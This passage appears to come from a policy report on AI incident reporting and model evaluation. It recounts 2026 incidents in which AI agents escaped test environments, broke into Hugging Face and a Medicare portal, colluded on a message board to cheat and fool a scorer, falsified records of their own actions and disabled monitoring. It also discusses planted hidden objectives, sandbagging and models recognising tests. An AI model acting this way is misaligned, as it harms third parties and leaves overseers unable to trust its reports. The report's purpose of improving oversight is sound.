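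### Narrow or wide thresholds

The practical argument for a narrow threshold is that an agency could receive more reports than it can handle. This is a serious worry for Article 73, which will cover high-risk systems throughout the EU economy, but the argument is less convincing for frontier developers because there are so few of them. According to the complaint in California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported by Xinhua, the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If five developers each reported 80 such incidents a year and an official spent four hours on each incident, the work would take 1,600 hours, or roughly one full-time job. There could be far more near misses, but developers could report those as monthly totals with a few examples.

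Legal exposure is a better argument. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what someone suing the company would want to prove. For example, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that they should write less in their reports.

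SB 53 gives companies that report incidents only limited protection. Journalists can't get the reports through a public records request, but the emergency services office can send them to other state agencies. Pilots who report to NASA get much stronger protection. California could offer developers something similar for incidents that hurt nobody, although it would then need other evidence to penalise a company for carelessness.

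A narrow threshold, by contrast, mostly produces reports of events that a government would hear about anyway. If an AI system killed 50 people, the news would cover it long before the 15-day deadline. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should report what is most likely to change the government's view of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They see little reason for such a narrow threshold when the report is only a few lines long. They would keep narrow categories for more demanding disclosures, and let companies report less urgent events periodically or in anonymised totals.

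Voluntary disclosure hasn't made up for the narrow laws. California says in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has called its efforts since the hack extensive and transparent, and that it now supports a stronger version of SB 53. OpenAI may support it partly because a wider duty to report would also bind its competitors.

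For frontier developers, the case for a wide threshold seems stronger, if the first notice is short and an honest report of a harmless event carries no penalty. A wide threshold would help with subtle misbehaviour only where the developer had noticed something. In the invented example, engineers traced five of the 1,000 false passes to the agent. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report those five. Under a wider rule, reporting them would give the regulator a reason to ask how many of the other passes anyone had checked.

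## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no such incident has clearly met the threshold for compulsory reporting under American state laws on frontier AI. Governments therefore learned of the incidents mainly in other ways, and often late. The table compares five cases, and the figures in brackets show the time since each incident began.

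| Incident | When it happened | Who first noticed | When the developer knew | When an authority heard | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July (9 days) | OpenAI told the EU AI Office; date not established | Break-in: 16 July (5 days). OpenAI's role: 21 July (10 days) |
| OpenAI's agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | By 24 September (97 days) |
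| Anthropic's models in cybersecurity tests | Not established | Anthropic | Not established | Not established | Between 30 July and 9 September |
| Anthropic's model and the false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic | Late September (2 to 3 months) | Early October (2 to 3 months) | Not established |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | After a wait of nearly 2 months |

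The list is not complete. Other incidents in 2026 involved a German website, visa applications and the website of Epoch AI, a research group.

The developers found three of the five cases themselves, but slowly. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took two to three months to find the false police tip. Hugging Face, the only victim in the table known to have caught the agents itself, took at most five days.

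### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private collections of code.

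Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not yet know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

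On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. At first its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

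Establishing what had happened took evidence from both companies, because Hugging Face could see the attack but not its source, and OpenAI hadn't recognised the attack in its agents' logs. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI claims to have discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report attributes the discovery more to the company's own alert, but in both accounts Hugging Face's public notice came first.

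### Warnings inside OpenAI

The alert of 19 July wasn't the first. OpenAI's report describes three earlier occasions when its staff or tools noticed that something was wrong.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Days until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw forbidden internet access | The activity continued | 55 |
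| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using an improvised message board | The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop | 23 |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July | 15 |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in the research systems | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests | 1 |

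Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. If OpenAI had kept the tests paused until it understood the earlier alerts, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened when it did.

No one person at OpenAI seems to have had all of the company's evidence. One team saw the agents' messages in May, and responders found the message board in June. But OpenAI admits in its report that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its importance. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

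This is a problem for any regulator that relies on asking companies questions. If an official had asked those leaders on 6 July whether OpenAI's agents had been communicating with one another without permission, the leaders might honestly have said no. Neither fines for lying nor a promise of leniency would have produced a better answer. The official would have had to question the team that saw the messages in May or examine the logs.

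OpenAI would have struggled to decide which of these events was worth reporting. On 27 June the responders saw agents behaving oddly in a test of their hacking ability, where odd behaviour is easy to dismiss. The warnings look obvious in the table because the reader can see that an attack followed.

### How the public account grew

On 21 July, OpenAI described an attack that had happened earlier that month. Hugging Face published a detailed account of the attack on 29 July. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff disclosed that the agents had used an unauthorised message board and that the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the same day as an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which studies the safety of AI systems.

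The public learned about the missed warnings 36 days after the first announcement. California legislators had questioned OpenAI's security specialist on 10 August, more than two weeks before they could read about those warnings in the report.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the published accounts. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and almost all text. Hugging Face's was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its own systems, which outside experts can check more easily. Forlini also noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions could help show whether the agents had ignored a clear order or filled a gap in a vague one, which matters for assigning blame.

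### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw text in which the models reason before they act. Regulators and outside researchers rarely see such material. It allowed the investigators to study both what the agents did and why.

Investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board to help one another cheat on the hacking test. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged some 70,000 messages in all.

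According to METR and Redwood, the agents already had a general way to cheat on the test within about four hours of starting the board. Their most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, since it might otherwise notice the cheating and fail them. Many news reports had wrongly said that the agents broke in to steal the test answers. The investigators also found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions.

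That motive is more troubling than wanting to steal answers, but Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a harmful change to some code and described it misleadingly. A regulator deciding whether a model had deceived its developer would need to distinguish fooling a scoring program from fooling the engineers who rely on it, and could hardly do that without the transcripts.

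The investigation had narrow limits, however. OpenAI defined the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from those seven days. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. It excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had compromised computer systems
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident
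- whether its planned fixes were likely to work

The investigators' mandate covered only 7 to 13 July, and all four dates on which OpenAI noticed something wrong fell outside that period. The investigators could describe what the agents did during the attack, but they had no mandate to ask why the company hadn't stopped them in May or June. They also couldn't cover the agents' continued activity inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

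METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, so they did not have the motive that led the factory auditors in Gujarat to report false readings. But OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and the questions, and it supplied the data. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. For most of what happened before 7 July and after 13 July, the public depends on OpenAI's own account.

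Even so, the findings on behaviour are strong evidence. They rest on a large set of original records, the investigators stated their limits clearly, and several of the findings embarrassed the company that supplied the records. Greenblatt says OpenAI's cooperation sets "an excellent precedent", and it does compared with the access most developers have given outsiders. But a regulator that copied the arrangement should set the dates and the questions itself.

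### The email to Services Australia

The Medicare case shows how a report can go astray after a developer decides to make one. Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics website and retrieved both public and non-public data. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. It was still 18 June in the United States at the time. OpenAI said it found no evidence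 that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an inbox the agency keeps for tips from the public.

The agency's security staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability was real. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

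In total, the news took 92 days to travel from the breach to the Prime Minister's office:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 |

If Services Australia had read the email at once and called the Prime Minister's office the same day, the office would still have learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. Faster work inside the government could have removed only about a tenth of the delay. Most of the rest was the time OpenAI took to find the incident, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that time.

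Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 24 September 2026). OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The delay is understandable, because a company that reports too early may have to correct itself in public. But Services Australia's website was vulnerable during the delay, and the agency could have started fixing it after a one-line warning.

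The documents became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. They revealed how both the company and the government had handled the breach, though Parliament had not discovered the breach itself. The messages show, for example, that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

### Cases found in old records or by outsiders

The Medicare incident came to light because OpenAI searched its past records. Anthropic did the same and found that its models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had described three such incidents by the California hearing on 10 August. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth, which its first scan had missed.

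Searching old records is one of the few ways to find incidents that no victim noticed. However, a developer has to keep the records, think of the right thing to search for, and be willing to publish what it finds. Anthropic's report on its incidents is some evidence of that willingness, but outsiders can't tell how many unusual results a developer looked at and decided not to count.

The false police tip was different because a public authority received it. A police department gets many tips that turn out to be wrong, so one more would not stand out. The department may notice that a tip is false but has little reason to attribute it to an AI model.

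Outsiders played a larger part in the Google case, in which Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Journalists cannot compel a company to answer, but the company has less to gain from silence if it expects the story to appear anyway. UK government testers also reported an incident involving one of Anthropic's models, separate from the four that Anthropic disclosed.

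### What the authorities did next

American state officials acted fairly quickly after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face hack. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general sent the company a letter demanding transparency and telling it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama then opened its own investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws.

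Not every official account was accurate. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement of the letter, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. The error matters because a regulator that thinks the danger comes from released products might check a company's public models and ignore those used only in its internal research.

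California opened a formal investigation in September, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, the state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a continuing investigation into incidents involving the company's models. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

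The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI answered the state with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem with misaligned models.

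The investigation did lead to an important admission by OpenAI that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the total is of limited use without descriptions of the cases, which could range from an agent briefly visiting a forbidden web page to another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

California now wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Boone reports that the state's case rests partly on public nuisance law, which lets a government act against conduct that endangers the public. This avoids the question of whether SB 53 required a report. It also means the state may have to obtain in court the evidence it failed to get by subpoena, which could take years.

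OpenAI had told the EU AI Office about the hack. The Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press coverage. It sent both companies requests for information in October, about three months after the attack. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU organisations.

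As of 6 December 2026, the EU had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fischer and Presta wrote a week earlier that the Office had already opened an investigation, but they were probably referring to these requests.

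Criminal law has been less useful. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. When an agent acts on its own, it is hard to name a person who intended the attack. Prosecutors therefore have less reason to investigate than after an ordinary hack, and victims can expect less help from police in identifying who was responsible.

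### Signs that many incidents are missing

By California's count, about two-thirds of the incidents OpenAI acknowledged were missing from the public record. The full total covers only incidents OpenAI had found, so it can't show how many the company missed.

If Anthropic's first scan found three of the four incidents now known, it found at most 75% of the total, because any incident still undiscovered would lower the rate. The percentage is very rough with only four cases, but the fourth incident shows that a developer can search in earnest and still miss something serious.

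Investigators can estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two independent searches. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, marking those in one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose two teams search the same agent logs without consulting each other. The first finds 30 incidents and the second finds 20, including 15 that the first also found. The first team therefore found 75% of the second team's incidents. If it found about 75% of all incidents, the total is about 40 (30 ÷ 0.75). Together the teams found 35 different incidents, so about five are still missing.

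The estimate will be too low if both teams find the easy cases and miss the hard ones, which is likely with AI agents. For example, both teams may search for attempts to reach the internet but not check whether the agents' test results are true. Still, a regulator would learn more from the estimate than from a single company's count.

The known starting date has also moved earlier. OpenAI first described an attack in July, but its later report traces the message board back to 13 May, 59 days before the main attack. That day, one of its agents used a stranger's exposed login to look for a file on Hugging Face. Data from Transluce, an AI research group, have moved the earliest known agent activity back by months.

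Even OpenAI's inventory of its own models was incomplete. By 23 July the company's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but they then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. A regulator that accepted the first report would have been wrong for six days, with no sign of the error.

Trends are hard to infer from these reports. Most of the known incidents became public between July and October, but some had happened earlier, and developers probably searched harder after the Hugging Face attack. The rise in reports over those months may mean that agents became more dangerous, that developers searched more carefully, or both. The lack of reports in the spring does not show that agents behaved well then.

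### Which channels worked

An affected company exposed the Hugging Face attack, and developers found the Medicare breach, Anthropic's test incidents and the false police tip through their own searches. Journalists forced Google to speak, and government testers reported another case. Outside investigators, parliament and California's legal demands later supplied motives, dates and a count for incidents that officials already knew about.

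There is no public sign that a consumer complaint, a listening session or a mandated audit brought any of these incidents to light. This is unsurprising because consumers were not the ones attacked and no law required a yearly audit of these developers' safety practices. The role of whistleblowers is harder to judge because their reports to California are confidential. Several people at OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June, but officials gave no public indication of knowing about them until August.

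Compulsory incident reports also revealed little. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, although lawyers dispute whether it had to. The incidents are weak evidence against compulsory reporting, because the American reporting thresholds excluded almost everything that happened and the EU could not fine anyone until August.

The cases that surfaced are also unrepresentative, because an agent that attacks a technology company with good security staff is more likely to be caught than one that enters a small charity's website. Suppose agents break into 100 well-defended technology companies and 100 small websites. If the companies notice half of the break-ins and the website owners notice 2%, a regulator could hear about 50 break-ins at companies and two at small websites. It might then decide that agents mostly threaten technology companies and send its help to them, even though the small organisations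 need it more.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the entries in the table, but they also searched their records and published what they found. A developer that never searched its records would not appear in the table.

The sample is most misleading about subtle misbehaviour. Almost every case in the table involved an agent that contacted someone outside the company, which left evidence on another organisation's computers or gave the developer unusual network traffic to search for. An agent that records failed software tests as passes leaves no such evidence and creates no unusual traffic.

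The Hugging Face transcripts give a rare view of AI agents working together to cheat on a test. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the cheating but did not join the attack. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%, some of which may have been impossible. Someone with time to read only a fifth of the transcripts could therefore start with those tasks. But outsiders read these transcripts only because other agents had attacked Hugging Face and the company noticed. If all 1,200 had stayed inside OpenAI's test environment and cheated there, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report, and METR and Redwood would probably never have seen the records.

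## Tests of the models themselves

A regulator can have someone give a model tasks and record what it does, rather than wait for a victim to notice an attack. Few regulators have the staff for this, so the tester is usually a government research institute or an outside group such as METR. One of the best-known institutes is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of a government department but isn't a regulator and can't fine anyone.

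Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and analysed 43 runs. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI gave the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

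AISI had set out to measure what a model can do, but the nine runs were evidence of what it does without being asked. A regulator needs to know about both, and can learn little about a model's conduct from its ability score.

Models' abilities have also become harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR would have needed more hard tasks, and it takes time to write and check tasks that a frontier model can't already do.

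### What an evaluator can see

The evidence an evaluator can gather depends on what the developer lets them see. The table compares five kinds of access, using the earlier example of an AI agent that records failed software tests as passes.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | How it could expose the false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | The model's answers and actions | Rerun the tests that the agent recorded as passed |
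| Visible reasoning | The text in which the model works through a problem before it acts | Look for a plan to record a false pass |
| Internal workings (white-box) | The model's weights, and its internal activity as it runs | Look for signs that the model treats the pass as false |
| Training data | The texts, tasks and rewards that shaped the model | Check whether training rewarded false passes |
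| Records of real use | Logs of the model's work for customers or staff | Measure how often false passes happen outside tests |

More access doesn't guarantee an answer, because a model's written output can leave out what drove its behavior, and the tools for reading its internal activity are still imprecise. Records of real use are the most direct evidence of harm, but they contain customers' private work.

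An outside evaluator usually gets only some of this. METR (2026) had ten business days to test a later version, Mythos 5.1, and read its visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR relied mainly on the information from Anthropic and used its own tests as a supplement.

### A model with a planted objective

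It's hard to judge how useful each kind of access is, because nobody knows which flaws an ordinary model has. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking other researchers to find it.

The flaw concerned reward models. A developer often trains a language model by having a second model, the reward model, score its answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. They then planted the objective in three steps:

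1. They trained the language model on made-up documents that described the 52 mistakes as if they were real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of them, so that it would, for instance, add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.
3. They trained it not to admit what it was doing when someone asked.

The model also exploited the five mistakes it had only read about. This was good evidence that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, instead of 47 separate habits.

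Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

The successful teams tested the model's behaviour, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. For example, a team that found internal activity related to reward models could search the training data for that subject and find the made-up documents.

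Many outside evaluators work under conditions closer to the fourth team's, which is worrying for regulators. But the experiment involved only one model and four teams, and it can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the fourth team had neither. The made-up documents were also an unusually good clue, since they almost stated the objective.

### Later auditing experiments

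In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same flawed model to an AI agent. Working alone under realistic conditions, the agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages are a poor guide to what an AI auditor could do today. Combining investigations may still improve results, and a regulator could do this by commissioning several independent audits and pooling their findings.

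In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried to detect models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team couldn't reliably identify which ones, even with access to the models' internal workings. Extra training on a single correct answer did bring out the hidden ability. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

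The largest of these experiments is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't admit to. An AI agent that investigated them did best with tools that needed only the models' outputs. These tools used other models to write large numbers of varied questions, which a few people with three days can't match. That may explain why the fourth team in the earlier experiment failed using only outputs. Behaviours planted with made-up documents were much easier to find than those planted with examples of the behaviour.

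That last result suggests natural flaws could be harder to find than the planted objective was. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests. The agent may learn that recording a pass earns the reward whether or not the program works. No document in the training data would describe this, and the evidence would be spread over thousands of ordinary-looking tasks. The auditors in these experiments also knew there might be something to find, and the organisers could tell them whether they were right, which nobody can do for an auditor who finds nothing wrong with a real model.

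Natural flaws can also be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. In AISI's hacking test, the misconduct appeared in about a fifth of the runs. At that rate, an evaluator who did ten runs would have about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Rare behaviour

Most of the behaviour that worries regulators is much rarer than that. Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests and the model behaves well in all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

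(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A popular model can have a billion uses, so a failure rate just under the limit would still mean almost a million failures.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
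|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses would happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses, but 3,000 tests would have only a 0.3% chance of catching it even once. Society can live with 1,000 rude replies, but not with 1,000 break-ins at other companies.

The rule also assumes that the evaluator recognises every failure. In the earlier example, engineers noticed only 1% of the false passes. If an evaluator also noticed only 1% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests would provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound would be 10% instead of 0.1%. Repeating the same tests causes a similar problem. If an evaluator runs 30 situations 100 times each and the model's behaviour depends mainly on the situation, the 3,000 tests provide evidence about only 30 situations.

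An evaluator has a better chance of finding rare failures by testing the situations where they are most likely. An agent that rarely falsifies a test might do so in one case out of 100 when the task is impossible. Three hundred tests with impossible tasks would then have a 95% chance of catching it. OpenAI's agents discussed cheating mostly on the hardest tasks, so hard tasks are a promising place to look. However, the evaluator has to guess the right situation, and the result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

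Another option is to search existing records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found its models' four break-ins. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. The fourth incident, from January, was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and Anthropic noticed the set only while collecting records to share with METR.

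Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. At five minutes each, a person would need about 400 working years to read them. The search found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. This is far stronger evidence than a few thousand tests could give, but only about models that reach the internet, because the filter could have discarded other transcripts, such as one of an agent falsifying a software test.

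### Volkswagen and evaluation awareness

These calculations fail if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". The best-known case of a product behaving differently under test involved cars.

US regulators relied on a laboratory test to approve diesel cars, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this test. According to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation, the software did so using the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The car ran its pollution controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road.

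Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years. Then the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in normal driving. The researchers fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on public roads, including from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had met the limit in the laboratory.

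California's air regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California retested them and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat the tests.

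Volkswagen's cars would have passed more laboratory tests too. The road measurements exposed the company because the software didn't detect that the cars were being tested, and because the university didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive them. An outsider can similarly test a chatbot through an ordinary account, but can't measure most of what an AI agent does for companies or inside its developer.

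In Volkswagen's case, engineers wrote the software to detect the test. A language model could learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which was which. Given one of each, the best of these models, which are now more than a year old, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

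Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose an agent falsifies results in 2% of hard tasks, except when it recognises a test, which it does nine times out of ten. An evaluator who ran 300 tests would have a 55% chance of finding no falsified results, and would then conclude from the 3/n rule that the rate was below 1%. If the agent never recognised a test, that chance would be about 0.2%.

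Models also mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence in the four break-ins that their supposedly simulated surroundings were real. So an evaluator can't be sure that a model will behave in real work as it did in a test, whether it followed the rules or broke them.

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, for example by building them from real tasks. They can also check a model's visible reasoning for remarks about being tested, though it is uncertain how long this will keep working. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, finds that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

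### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Because no single test is decisive, developers now combine many kinds of evidence into a written argument that their models are safe enough, and outsiders review it. Anthropic published a 186-page argument of this kind in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its classifiers (automatic filters) had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months.

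Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness (models recognising that they are being tested) may be more common than the company believes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this part of the argument for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

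Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe as of July was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

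A model that can't carry out a long and complicated plan in secret is fairly safe whatever its motives. But this reason for confidence gets weaker with each new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. In June 2026, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The two limits are measured differently, but the second is much higher.

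In the 2025 review, METR also thought that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't make obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly from experience with earlier models. Cotra, giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writes that companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or has only taught it to do well on those tests.

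METR had seen more evidence in 2025 than it did for the October review. That year Anthropic gave it an unredacted report, a critical review by an internal team, samples of test data, written answers and interviews with staff. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. A regulator that reads only the conclusions of such reviews could easily miss how much the evidence behind them varies.

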